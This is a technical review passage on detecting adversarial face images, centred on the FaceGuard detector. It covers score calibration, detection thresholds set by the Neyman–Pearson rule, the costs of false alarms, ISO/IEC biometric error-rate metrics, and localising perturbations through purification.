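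This is the probability that $x$ is adversarial in a collection where half the images are. FaceGuard trains on such a collection, since Algorithm 1 creates one adversarial face for every real one. An operator's probes will normally contain far fewer attacks. If $\pi$ is their share, Bayes' rule gives the probability $P$ that a probe is adversarial:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

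If one probe in 1,000 is adversarial, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of about 1.9% that the probe is adversarial, and a score of 0.999 corresponds to a probability of 50%.

Even this correction assumes that real attacks look like the generator's. A photo altered by some other method may resemble neither group of training images, so training may do little to constrain its score. Networks can also produce more extreme scores than their error rates justify. One could test for this by checking whether, in a test set that is half adversarial, about 80% of the images with scores near 0.8 are attacks. Deb and colleagues report accuracy at a detection threshold of 0.5, which does not test whether the scores behave like probabilities.

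During training, every face from the generator is labelled 1, for "adversarial", whether or not its perturbation prevents a match. The score therefore measures signs of alteration rather than whether the attack succeeds. When Deb and colleagues increased the perturbation size $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 1.25, the scores rose too. A faint perturbation that defeats the matcher could thus score lower than a stronger one that fails.

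A score can rank images well even if its exact value means little. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which one team entered two versions of the same detector, PerturbationNet. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The two versions had AUCs of 0.9995 and 0.9992, so both ranked the images almost perfectly. Yet at the thresholds the team had chosen, one version wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean images and the other 17.0%. The versions differed in their number of training epochs and their numerical precision. A good threshold for one version of a detector may not suit another, so an operator has to set it for the version in use.

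### The detector and the discriminator

FaceGuard has two networks, a detector and a discriminator, that learn to separate real faces from altered ones. Both begin with the same four convolutional layers. The detector gives one score for the whole photo, while the discriminator, which helps make the generator's faces realistic, adds a fifth convolutional layer and scores patches of the image separately.

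The most important difference is that the generator trains only against the discriminator. At every step, gradients from the discriminator show how each pixel would have to change for the face to pass as real. The generator can therefore learn to remove a trace that the discriminator relies on, but it gets no gradients from the detector.

Deb and colleagues tested how much this separation matters, using equal numbers of real faces and AdvFaces images from LFW.

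| Training arrangement | Accuracy on AdvFaces (%) |
|---|---|
| Detector doubles as the discriminator | 50.00 |
| Detector trains after the generator is finished | 52.01 |
| Detector and generator train together, with a separate discriminator | 99.84 |

A detector that puts every image in the same class has an accuracy of exactly 50% when the two classes are the same size. Deb and colleagues expected this result when the detector is also the discriminator. The generator tries to make its faces match real ones, and if it succeeds completely, $a(x)=r(x)$ and the best possible score is 0.5 for every image.

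The generated faces must still contain traces that distinguish them from real ones, because a separate detector reaches 99.84%. The generator probably keeps removing whichever traces are currently used by the model it is trained against, while a detector outside that training can go on using them. Attackers who obtain a copy of the detector could optimise their images against it in the same way.

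In the second arrangement, the generator never trains against the detector, and the detector's adversarial examples all come from the finished version of the generator. If this detector passed every real face, its accuracy of 52.01% would mean it caught only about 4% of the AdvFaces images. Deb and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of variation over time. A finished generator may leave a characteristic pattern, which a detector can learn to recognise without learning anything that helps it detect AdvFaces images. If variation over time is what matters, training the detector on images from copies of the generator saved at many stages should work about as well as joint training, but Deb and colleagues do not report testing this.

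Joint training with a separate discriminator avoids both problems, because the attacks keep changing and the generator has no incentive to hide them from the detector. The resulting detector is 99.84% accurate, with 30 errors in 18,328 images. It flagged 28 real faces and missed two AdvFaces images. The missed images scored 0.42 and 0.28, so neither was an extremely confident error. The paper gives only one accuracy for each arrangement, but a gap of almost 48 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

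### Earlier detectors that used pixels

Before FaceGuard, researchers had tried several other sources for a score. An IBM software library, described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), already offered separate detectors for input images and for a network's internal activations. Many operators buy their matcher as a closed product and cannot inspect its layers, so they cannot use a detector that needs the matcher's activations.

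The simplest design is a binary network that works directly on pixels. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, first trained an ordinary image classifier and used it to make adversarial copies of its training images. They then trained a second network on both sets of images, with clean images labelled 0 and adversarial ones 1. The finished detector takes only the image as input and does not use the classifier. Their experiments used small pictures of digits and everyday objects, not faces.

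FaceGuard's detector computes its score in essentially the same way. Deb and colleagues trained both this detector and the one by Gong and colleagues on stored examples of the six test attacks. Their mean accuracies on LFW were nearly the same, at 97.12% for FaceGuard's detector and 97.54% for the other. This suggests that FaceGuard's later advantage comes from its training images rather than a better network.

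### Hand-designed image statistics

Other detectors calculated a few chosen properties of the image. UAP-D, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, targets universal perturbations, meaning single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any photo. Kilany and Mahfouz list its method as principal component analysis (PCA) followed by a support vector machine (SVM). PCA finds the directions $v_i$ in which a collection of images varies most, and describes each image by its position along them:

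$$c_i(x)=v_i\cdot(x-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average image. The SVM then fits a boundary that separates real from adversarial images with as wide a margin as possible.

Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes each coordinate by $v_i\cdot\delta$. A universal perturbation causes the same shift in every photo, apart from any clipping of pixel values. A simple boundary can therefore detect the shift if it is large compared with the natural differences between faces. An attack that computes a new $\delta$ for each photo produces shifts in many directions, so the method loses this advantage. UAP-D works from the image alone and needs no access to the matcher.

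SmartBox is harder to pin down. Goel, Singh and Agarwal (2018), in *SmartBox*, released it as an open-source toolbox containing several detection and repair methods. The FaceGuard comparison treats it as a single detector, which the paper describes in one place as "adaptive noise" and in another as entropy detection. Image entropy usually measures how widely the grey levels are spread:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

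where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with grey level $k$. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits. If an attack makes half its pixels slightly brighter and the other half slightly darker, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The effect is much smaller in a real photo, which already contains many grey levels, and ordinary camera noise can raise entropy too. A warp mostly moves existing grey levels around, so it hardly changes the measure at all.

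Both descriptions fit adaptive noise reduction, a 2017 method by Liang and colleagues. It uses entropy to choose how strongly to smooth an image, then checks whether smoothing changes the recognition network's output. If this is the SmartBox method that Deb and colleagues tested, it needs the matcher's outputs but not its inner layers. Its accuracy in their tests stayed the same whichever attacks were available for training, so it apparently applies a fixed rule rather than learning from examples.

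### The matcher's internal activations

A third group of detectors looked for unusual activity inside the matcher, because a perturbation has to pass through the matcher's layers to change the embedding and may leave signs there.

Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, recorded the average response of each layer to 40,000 undistorted face photos. For a new photo, they measured how far each layer's response departed from its average, using the Canberra distance:

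$$\Psi_i(x)=\sum_z\frac{|\phi_i(x)_z-\mu_{iz}|}{|\phi_i(x)_z|+|\mu_{iz}|}$$

Here $\phi_i(x)_z$ is the $z$-th value in layer $i$, and $\mu_{iz}$ is its average. Dividing by the size of the values makes the differences relative, so a response of 0.1 where the average is 0.3 counts as much as a response of 10 where the average is 30. The matcher, VGG-Face, has 20 intermediate layers, so each photo yields 20 distances, which an SVM combines into a score.

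The score measures how unusual a photo is for the matcher, and an attack is only one possible cause. Goswami and colleagues found that very bright or dark lighting and exceptionally poor image quality led to false alarms. Many of their test distortions were easy to see, such as black grid lines or a bar across the eyes. The method needs full access to the matcher's layers, and an operator who replaces the matcher has to compute new averages and retrain the SVM.

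Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, compared each photo with representatives of 500 identities instead of an average face. Each representative was either the mean of that person's feature vectors or the most central of those vectors. They measured the photo's distance from every representative after each of the matcher's 16 main blocks, which gave 8,000 distances. These distances show how the photo's features change as the matcher processes it, including which identities they move toward or away from.

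A second network turned this path into a score through a sigmoid. This network was either a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes in all the distances together, or a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a sequence model that can follow the path block by block. Both need access to the matcher's inner layers. Massoli and colleagues found untargeted attacks harder to detect, possibly because they stop as soon as the identity changes and so stay close to the original image. This is a drawback for detecting obfuscation, which needs no target identity.

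Deb and colleagues concluded from their comparison that the matcher's intermediate features mainly represent identity and contain little that helps to detect attacks. This is plausible because training encourages a matcher to discard information that doesn't help to distinguish people. But the comparison may have disadvantaged the method of Massoli and colleagues. Their published detector used a different matcher from ArcFace, which the test attacks were designed to evade, and Deb and colleagues say they changed only the detector's training data. A perturbation designed for ArcFace may disturb another network's layers much less.

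More recent detectors still work from the image, and some use large pretrained encoders such as CLIP. PerturbationNet, whose better version won the detection track of the 2025 competition, is a lightweight convolutional network with small filters. It learns a separate score for each of ten attack types and adds them to get the adversarial score. Another team gave its network several processed versions of each photo, including greyscale and JPEG-compressed copies. Tremoço and colleagues suggest that these extra versions gave the network a better representation of clean images, which would help explain why it wrongly flagged only 0.43% of them.

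## How the detection threshold is set and what errors follow

An operator turns adversarial scores into decisions by choosing a detection threshold $\tau$ and flagging every probe that scores above it. The choice determines two error rates:

$$f(\tau)=\frac{\text{real faces with }D(x)>\tau}{\text{all real faces}}\qquad m(\tau)=\frac{\text{adversarial faces with }D(x)\le\tau}{\text{all adversarial faces}}$$

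Here $f$ is the false alarm rate and $m$ is the miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Raising the threshold $\tau$ reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Only a better detector can reduce both error rates at once.

### FaceGuard's errors at a threshold of 0.5

Deb and colleagues set the detection threshold $\tau$ to 0.5 for FaceGuard and for the nine detectors they compared it with. On LFW, FaceGuard flagged 28 of 9,164 real faces (0.31%) and missed 46 of 54,984 adversarial faces (0.08%).

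These counts reproduce the published accuracies. For each attack, the team tested the same 9,164 real faces together with 9,164 altered ones, so if $M$ is the number of missed attacks,

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{28+M}{18{,}328}$$

| Attack | Missed | All errors | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, SemanticAdv (each) | 0 | 28 | 99.85 |
| AdvFaces | 2 | 30 | 99.84 |
| GFLM | 44 | 72 | 99.61 |

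All six accuracies include the same 28 false alarms, which are the only errors for four of the attacks. A detector with no false alarms and 28 missed attacks would also have an accuracy of 99.85%, but its operator would have to deal with undetected adversarial images instead of clean images flagged by mistake.

The false alarm rate of 0.31% is an estimate based on 28 alarms in 9,164 photos. If the photos were independent, these counts would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.20% and 0.44%, but the uncertainty is probably larger because the photos show only 1,680 people. Deb and colleagues found that falsely flagged faces tended to be in extreme poses, and that faces in missed attacks tended to be partly covered, for example by a hat. A camera that often photographs people from the side could therefore have a higher false alarm rate than the one measured on LFW.

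A lower threshold would catch some of the missed attacks. For example, a $\tau$ of 0.25 would catch both of the missed AdvFaces images, which scored above that value. The FaceGuard paper does not report how many real faces score between 0.25 and 0.5, so we don't know how many extra false alarms this would cause.

### How many flags are correct

What a flag means depends on $\pi$, the share of all probes that are adversarial, which is normally far below the 50% of the FaceGuard tests. The share of flagged probes that really are adversarial is

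$$P(\text{adversarial}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi\,(1-m)}{\pi\,(1-m)+(1-\pi)\,f}$$

With FaceGuard's error rates on LFW, one million probes would produce these flags:

| Adversarial probes | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 499,582 | 1,528 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 3,052 | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3,055 | 3% |

Catching every attack would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct, which would still be about 25% when one probe in 1,000 is adversarial. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of attacks, here 0.1%, and for nine in ten it has to be about 0.011%.

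### Why accuracy and AUC do not settle the threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs the operator $c_f$ and a missed attack costs $c_m$. The average cost per probe is

$$C(\tau)=(1-\pi)\,f(\tau)\,c_f+\pi\,m(\tau)\,c_m$$

Choosing $\tau$ for the highest accuracy on a half-adversarial test set amounts to assuming that half of all probes are attacks and that both errors cost the same. If the scores were ideal, meaning that they equalled the probability of an attack in a half-adversarial collection, the cheapest threshold would satisfy

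$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_f}{c_m}$$

With one attack in 1,000 probes, a threshold of 0.5 is best only if a missed attack is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is 100 times as harmful, the best threshold is about 0.91, and if it is 10,000 times as harmful, about 0.09. FaceGuard's scores are not ideal probabilities, so it is better for an operator to measure $f$ and $m$ at several thresholds and compare the expected harm than to use these values directly.

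The area under the curve (AUC) avoids the choice of threshold by averaging over all of them, including many that no operator would use. If 0.1% of real faces score higher than every attack and the rest score lower than every attack, the AUC is 0.999, but the detector catches no attacks at a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 0.1%. One partial remedy is to compute the area only over the range of false alarm rates that matters, such as 0 to 0.1%.

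Comparing detectors at a fixed threshold of 0.5 can also understate how well they separate real from adversarial faces. Several of the detectors compared with FaceGuard had accuracies close to 50% on some attacks. Their scores may not have separated the two kinds of face, or nearly all the scores may have fallen on the same side of 0.5. In the second case, a different threshold might have given much higher accuracy. Comparing detection rates at the same false alarm rate would distinguish the two cases.

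### Setting the threshold from scores on real faces

An operator can set $\tau$ for a particular false alarm rate using only real faces. This is convenient because real faces are plentiful and nobody knows which attacks will come. The calibration images should not have been used to train the detector, since a network often performs unusually well on its training images.

The simplest method uses an empirical quantile. The operator scores the calibration images, sorts the scores and chooses $\tau$ so that only the permitted share lies above it. With a 1% limit and 1,000 images, $\tau$ is the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten images above it.

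*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this method for SAEgis, a detector that protects models that take both images and text. The target false alarm rate is 2%, and each calibration set contains 100 clean images, so about two of them lie above the threshold. The paper says that this ensures a false alarm rate of at most 2%, which is true for those 100 images but may not be for future ones. If the images are independent and ties are rare, the true rate averages about 3% and has about a 68% chance of exceeding 2%.

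Larger calibration sets bring the true rate closer to the target, but it can still fall above or below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each and set a quantile threshold on each to keep the true rate below 5%. Only about half of the thresholds did so. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

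*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) shows the size of these deviations in watermark detection. With a target of 5%, false alarm rates ranged from 2.38% to 8.62% over 20 random splits of the data into groups of 200 and 800. The standard deviation was 1.82 percentage points, close to the 1.7 or so that simple sampling theory predicts for groups of this size. Chance in the choice of calibration data can therefore explain nearly all of the spread.

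### The Neyman–Pearson rule

Tong and colleagues replace the plain quantile with a stricter rule that limits the risk from an unlucky calibration set. The rule is named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, whose approach to testing caps one kind of error and then minimises the other. The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the false alarm rate and a tolerance $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the rate exceeds that limit.

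Let $q$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all real faces would exceed. Nobody knows $q$, but a threshold breaks the limit only if it lies below it. The operator sorts the $n$ calibration scores from lowest to highest, $T_{(1)}\le\dots\le T_{(n)}$, and considers setting $\tau=T_{(k)}$. This threshold lies below $q$ only if at most $n-k$ of the scores lie above $q$. Each score lies above $q$ with probability $\alpha$, so the probability of breaking the limit is at most

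$$v(k)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}\,(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The rule takes the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)\le\delta$. A larger $k$ would also satisfy the limit, but it would raise the threshold, and the detector would miss more attacks.

The highest score, $k=n$, offers the most protection. If even that is not enough, the calibration set is too small. Since $v(n)=(1-\alpha)^n$, the operator needs

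$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a false alarm limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2994.2$$

The smallest sufficient calibration set for the 0.1% target therefore has 2,995 real images. For the 2% target of SAEgis, the minimum is 149, so 100 images cannot support that target with 95% confidence, whatever the scores are. The 95% confidence means that if many operators followed the procedure for the 0.1% target, each with a new calibration set, at least 95% of them would have an actual false alarm rate of no more than 0.1%.

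With exactly 2,995 images, $\tau$ has to equal the highest score among them, so a single unusual photo can determine the threshold. Larger sets make the rule less severe, as this comparison for a limit of 0.1% shows:

| Calibration images | Images above τ, plain quantile | Risk that the true rate exceeds 0.1%, plain quantile | Images above τ, Neyman–Pearson rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 2 | 42% | 0 |
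| 9,164 | 9 | 57% | 4 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54% | 38 |

The middle row has the same number of images as the FaceGuard test took from LFW. At a threshold of 0.5, 28 of those LFW images raised false alarms, so an operator calibrating on them would have to raise $\tau$ until only four scored above it. More attacks might then go undetected, but the FaceGuard paper does not give the scores needed to estimate how many.

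Small calibration sets make the threshold stricter than necessary. With 2,995 images, the actual false alarm rate averages about 0.033%, a third of the limit. With 50,000 images, it averages about 0.078%, so the detector misses fewer adversarial images under the same guarantee.

### VoteAlign: calibration at a low false alarm rate

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson rule in a detector for general photos. The detector protects CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. Three small networks score features from inside CLIP, and VoteAlign compares their average score with the threshold $\tau$. A separate SVM then examines the same features, and the system flags an image only if both tests indicate an attack.

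If a clean image scores higher than an attack, raising $\tau$ far enough to clear the clean image also lets the attack through. The second test, an SVM, can clear the clean image and keep the attack flagged. Because the SVM only removes flags, the final false alarm rate is never higher than with the average score alone. When Wan and Yang trained the system ten times, the SVM removed 61.9% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

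For their main comparison, they set the threshold $\tau$ using 50,000 clean ImageNet images, with a false-alarm limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence. They then tested the detectors on another 100,000 clean images and on 3,066 successful attacks made with 40 steps of PGD. VoteAlign detected 99.97% of the attacks, missing one, and raised 27 false alarms. TTP, the strongest of the other methods, detected 95.56%, missing about 136, and raised 89 false alarms. Both stayed within the limit, and VoteAlign's result puts its true false-alarm rate below 0.0372% with 95% confidence.

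The gap was wider for APGD-DLR, a stronger variant of PGD that VoteAlign was not trained on. VoteAlign detected 99.48% of these attacks, and TTP detected 59.08%. All the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 3/255. They targeted CLIP's classification and were not designed to evade the detector. The results are strong evidence that a detector can combine a high detection rate with very few false alarms on ImageNet photos, but Wan and Yang did not test it on faces.

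In their experiments, the measured false alarm rate varied less with a larger calibration set. It ranged from 0.007% to 0.036% across different random sets of 3,000 images, and from 0.024% to 0.031% with 20,000 images.

### When the cameras or the people change

The Neyman–Pearson guarantee assumes that the calibration images are independent of one another and come from the same population as the future probes. The detector must also stay the same after calibration. Tong and colleagues name the first two conditions as a limitation of their method, and face data can easily violate both. Twenty photos of one person are not independent, so they provide less information than photos of twenty people. The population may change if an operator buys new cameras or starts serving a different group of users.

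Wan and Yang tested a rather extreme change. They took detectors with thresholds set on ImageNet and applied them to photos of food, textures and land seen from satellites. They then set new thresholds with 3,000 images from each new collection. The limit was 0.5% in both cases. These are the results for the satellite images:

| Detector | False alarms, ImageNet threshold (%) | Detection, ImageNet threshold (%) | False alarms, satellite threshold (%) | Detection, satellite threshold (%) |
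|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLID | 56.95 | 84.16 | 0.20 | 28.71 |
| Defend-CLIP | 0.00 | 8.91 | 0.45 | 52.48 |
| TTP | 0.05 | 99.01 | 0.05 | 99.01 |
| VoteAlign | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |

GeoLID's old threshold was far too low for satellite images and flagged more than half of the clean ones. The new threshold fixed the false alarms, but detection fell to 28.71% because much of the earlier detection rate had come from flagging images indiscriminately. Defend-CLIP's old threshold was too high, and the new one raised detection from 8.91% to 52.48%. An operator who monitored only false alarms would have noticed GeoLID's failure but not Defend-CLIP's.

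VoteAlign transferred well to the three new collections. It detected every attack, with false alarm rates of 0% on food and satellite images and 0.25% on textures. However, each collection had only 2,000 clean test images, and zero false alarms in 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%.

The detector in *USAD* (2026) compares small batches of images with a clean reference set. Its threshold was sensitive even to the harmless differences between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of the same kinds of objects. *USAD* suggests setting the threshold using clean images that include such differences. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a similar problem for detectors of malicious prompts to chatbots. A threshold that gives the intended false alarm rate on a carefully selected collection of harmless prompts may give a quite different rate on messages from real users.

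Image compression is a particular concern for photos that people upload. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, built a detector of adversarial images from how eight other networks responded to cropping. In a first test, it had an AUC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of clean generated images. They then tested it on images from a competition, keeping the threshold at 0.5. The false alarm rate was 6.7% among images with an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more, and 87.2% among those with a quality below 50. JPEG compression changed the networks' responses in much the same way as an adversarial perturbation did.

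FaceGuard's error rates also vary between face datasets. On a test set with equal numbers of real and adversarial images, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to twice the overall error rate. Averaged over the six attacks at a threshold of 0.5, this sum is 0.39% on LFW, 1.30% on FFHQ and 2.54% on CelebA. Deb and colleagues do not report the two rates separately for FFHQ and CelebA. But accuracy on FFHQ varies little between attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points, which suggests that most of the errors are false alarms shared by all six tests. If the false alarm rate on FFHQ is about 1.3% and one probe in 1,000 is adversarial, only about 7% of flagged probes would be adversarial.

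An overall false alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups. If people who use one type of camera supply a tenth of the probes and nobody else is falsely flagged, an overall rate of 0.1% means a rate of 1% for them. To guarantee the 0.1% limit for each type of camera, the operator would need at least 2,995 real images from each.

The calibration set may also contain unnoticed attacks, such as face photos from social media that people altered to protect their privacy. Such images tend to score high and push $\tau$ up, so the detector raises fewer false alarms than the limit permits and misses more attacks. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by adjusting the Neyman–Pearson rule to set $\tau$ at a lower-ranked score when some labels are wrong.

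Each new version of the detector also needs its own calibration. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to convert every version's scores to a common scale, on which a given score always corresponds to the same false alarm rate. In one test, the relative error in the false alarm rate was at most 2.3% for intended rates between 0.1% and 10%, and 7.2% for an intended rate of 0.01%. With a common scale, an operator could retrain the detector on new attacks without changing the threshold in every system that uses it.

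### A calibrated rule that made decisions worse

A calibration set does not help if the operator optimises the wrong quantity on it. Kim and colleagues' entry in a 2026 deepfake detection contest is a good example. They combined two detectors, one for fully generated images and one for manipulated faces, and at first classified an image as fake if either gave it a probability above 0.5. They then added a rule that also classified an image as fake if both probabilities exceeded a second, much lower threshold.

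They chose this threshold on 2,000 real and 5,000 fake images by subtracting the additional false alarms from the additional fakes caught. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Second threshold | Extra fakes caught | Extra false alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 825 (16.5%) | 392 (19.6%) | 433 |
| 0.06 | 578 (11.6%) | 173 (8.7%) | 405 |
| 0.10 | 356 (7.1%) | 94 (4.7%) | 262 |
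| 0.30 | 74 (1.5%) | 13 (0.7%) | 61 |

The team chose 0.04, which had the largest difference, and reported that accuracy on the calibration set rose from 78.0% to 84.6%. (The counts imply about 84.2%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) Yet 0.04 is the only value in the table at which the share of real images newly misclassified exceeds the share of fakes newly caught. It still had the largest difference because the calibration set had two and a half times as many fakes as real images.

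The rule improves accuracy only if more than about 54% of the images are fake. In the contest, the system correctly classified just 43% of the real images in one group and 57% in another. Kim and colleagues later described the rule as a net loss for any test set that was balanced or mostly real. In face recognition, where perhaps one probe in 1,000 is adversarial, a rule like this would catch at most 165 more attacks per million probes and add nearly 196,000 false alarms.

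### What a false alarm costs

The right limit on false alarms depends on whether the system rejects a flagged probe, sends it to a person for review or purifies it.

Rejecting flagged faces causes the most trouble for legitimate users. ArcFace alone fails to match 0.18% of same-person pairs on LFW. If the system also rejected every face that FaceGuard flagged at a threshold of 0.5, failures could rise to almost 0.5%. Some users could take another picture, which should help if an extreme pose caused the false alarm. It will not help if the cause is the camera or an app's photo compression, so the same people may be rejected repeatedly.

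The main burden of human review is staff time. At FaceGuard's LFW error rates, a million probes with 1,000 attacks among them would produce about 4,050 flags. At two minutes per flag, review would take about 135 hours, three quarters of it spent on false alarms. The reviewer usually can't confirm an attack by looking for the perturbation, since it is designed to be hard to see. But the reviewer can compare the probe with the enrolled image, and in an obfuscation attack the two still look like the same person. The reviewer can therefore correct the matcher's decision even without knowing whether anyone altered the photo.

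False alarms do much less harm when the system purifies flagged faces instead of rejecting them, because a wrongly flagged face can still match. FaceGuard's purification hardly lowered the true accept rate on real pairs. An operator that purifies flagged faces can therefore set a lower $\tau$, which catches more attacks, while one that rejects them needs a higher $\tau$ or a better detector. A system could also use two thresholds, so that it purifies faces with moderate scores and sends those with very high scores for review.

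### Error rates in biometric testing standards

Biometric testing has its own names for these errors. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard with the number 30107-3, defines two rates:

- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the system wrongly classifies as attacks. It corresponds to the false alarm rate.
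- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the system wrongly classifies as genuine. It corresponds to the miss rate for that type.

The standard requires a separate APCER for each type of attack, or "species". FaceGuard's overall miss rate of 0.08% combines the rates for six attacks, which are 0.48% for GFLM, 0.02% for AdvFaces and zero for the other four. For a given level of attacker skill and resources, the standard uses the rate of the most successful species, so the relevant figure would be 0.48% if an attacker at that level could carry out all six.

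An example in the ISO/IEC standard shows why average detection rates can mislead. One system detects nine types of attack every time and never detects the tenth, so its average is 90%. Another detects 85% of every type. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get through every time. ISO/IEC also warns that error rates measured on one set of attack types may not apply to another. The Neyman–Pearson rule limits false alarms on real faces but does not guarantee any detection rate.

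Published studies often combine the two rates into one number. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), on fake irises, reports their average, the ACER, and notes that researchers still use it for comparison with earlier work although the standard has deprecated it. When a test has equal numbers of real and adversarial images, accuracy is 100% minus the ACER, so FaceGuard's accuracy of 99.61% on GFLM corresponds to an ACER of 0.39%. Neither figure shows which error is more common. Studies also commonly report the equal error rate, the value at the threshold where the two rates are the same, but an operator rarely has a reason to choose that threshold.

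A more useful practice is to fix one error rate and report the other. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, defines BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100 as the false alarm rates when the system misses 10%, 5% and 1% of attacks. *FD-MAD* (2026), which detects face morphs (images that blend two people's faces), reports false alarm rates at miss rates of 1% and 20%. *MADPromptS* (2025), also on morphs, reports each error rate with the other held at 1%, 10% and 20%.

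Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a system that receives few attacks. If one probe in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches every attack, only about 9% of its flags will be correct. Researchers who test adversarial face detectors should therefore report the detection rate for each attack type at a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, as later comparisons do for FaceGuard at 0.2%. They should also report how many real faces they used to set the threshold and where those faces came from.

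ISO/IEC limits the standard to attacks at the capture device, such as a mask held up to a camera, so it does not cover adversarial image files. A person who submits an altered file bypasses the camera, which the industry calls an injection attack. ISO/IEC's separate standard for these attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the laboratory iBeta has begun testing products against a 2025 European specification, and that ISO/IEC plans to publish its standard in 2027.

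## How the perturbed regions are localised

FaceGuard's detector gives a single score for the whole photo, which does not show where an attacker altered it. The map of altered regions comes from the purifier, the network that repairs flagged faces. To repair a face, the purifier estimates the perturbation at every pixel, and the places where the estimate is large serve as the map. Deb and colleagues therefore get localisation as a by-product of repair, without training any network on photos in which somebody has marked the altered regions. (A detector that scored each cell of, say, a 7 × 7 grid could give a coarse map directly.)

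### From a flagged face to a heatmap

The purifier takes the aligned 160 × 160 pixel photo as input. It has the same layers as the generator, which shrink the image to a 40 × 40 grid with 256 values at each position, process it and enlarge it to full size. The output is the purification mask, $Pur(x_{adv})$, which has a number between −1 and 1 for each of the photo's 76,800 values.

FaceGuard then subtracts the mask from the photo, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and clips the result to that range to get the purified face, $x_{pur}$.

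If an attacker raises one value from 0.57 to 0.60, a mask value of 0.03 restores the original, 0 leaves the change in place, and −0.03 doubles it.

The heatmap needs only the size of each estimated change, not its sign. The FaceGuard paper gives no formula for combining the three colours, but a common choice for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$H_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{3} Pur(x_{adv})_{ijc}^2}$$

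Deb and colleagues show the result as a red heatmap over the face. The heatmap has no boundary between altered and unaltered pixels, so anyone who wants a definite region has to choose a cut-off.

By a rough count from the published layers, the purifier needs about 18 billion multiplications per photo, about a hundred times as many as the detector. This is another reason to purify only flagged faces.

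### How the purifier learns

The purifier trains on the generator's adversarial faces. The software still has the original of each one, so it can use three losses to measure how good the repair is.

The feature recovery loss is the negative cosine similarity between FaceNet's embeddings of the original and the purified face:

$$\mathcal L_{fr}=-\mathbb E_x\big[s(x,x_{pur})\big]$$

This reverses the generator's obfuscation loss, so the purifier learns to move the embedding back towards the original.

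The second loss concerns pixels. One part measures how far the purified face is from the original, and the other charges for the size of the mask, so that the purifier does not change more of the face than it has to:

$$\mathcal L_{perc}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\lVert x_{pur}-x\rVert_1+\lVert Pur(x_{adv})\rVert_2\Big]$$

The third, which Deb and colleagues call the bonafide loss, uses the detector's score for the purified face:

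$$\mathcal L_{bf}=\mathbb E_x\big[\log D(x_{pur})\big]$$

It falls as the score approaches 0, so it rewards repairs that the detector classifies as real. In total, the purifier minimises

$$\mathcal L_{Pur}=10\,\mathcal L_{fr}+1\,\mathcal L_{perc}+1\,\mathcal L_{bf}$$

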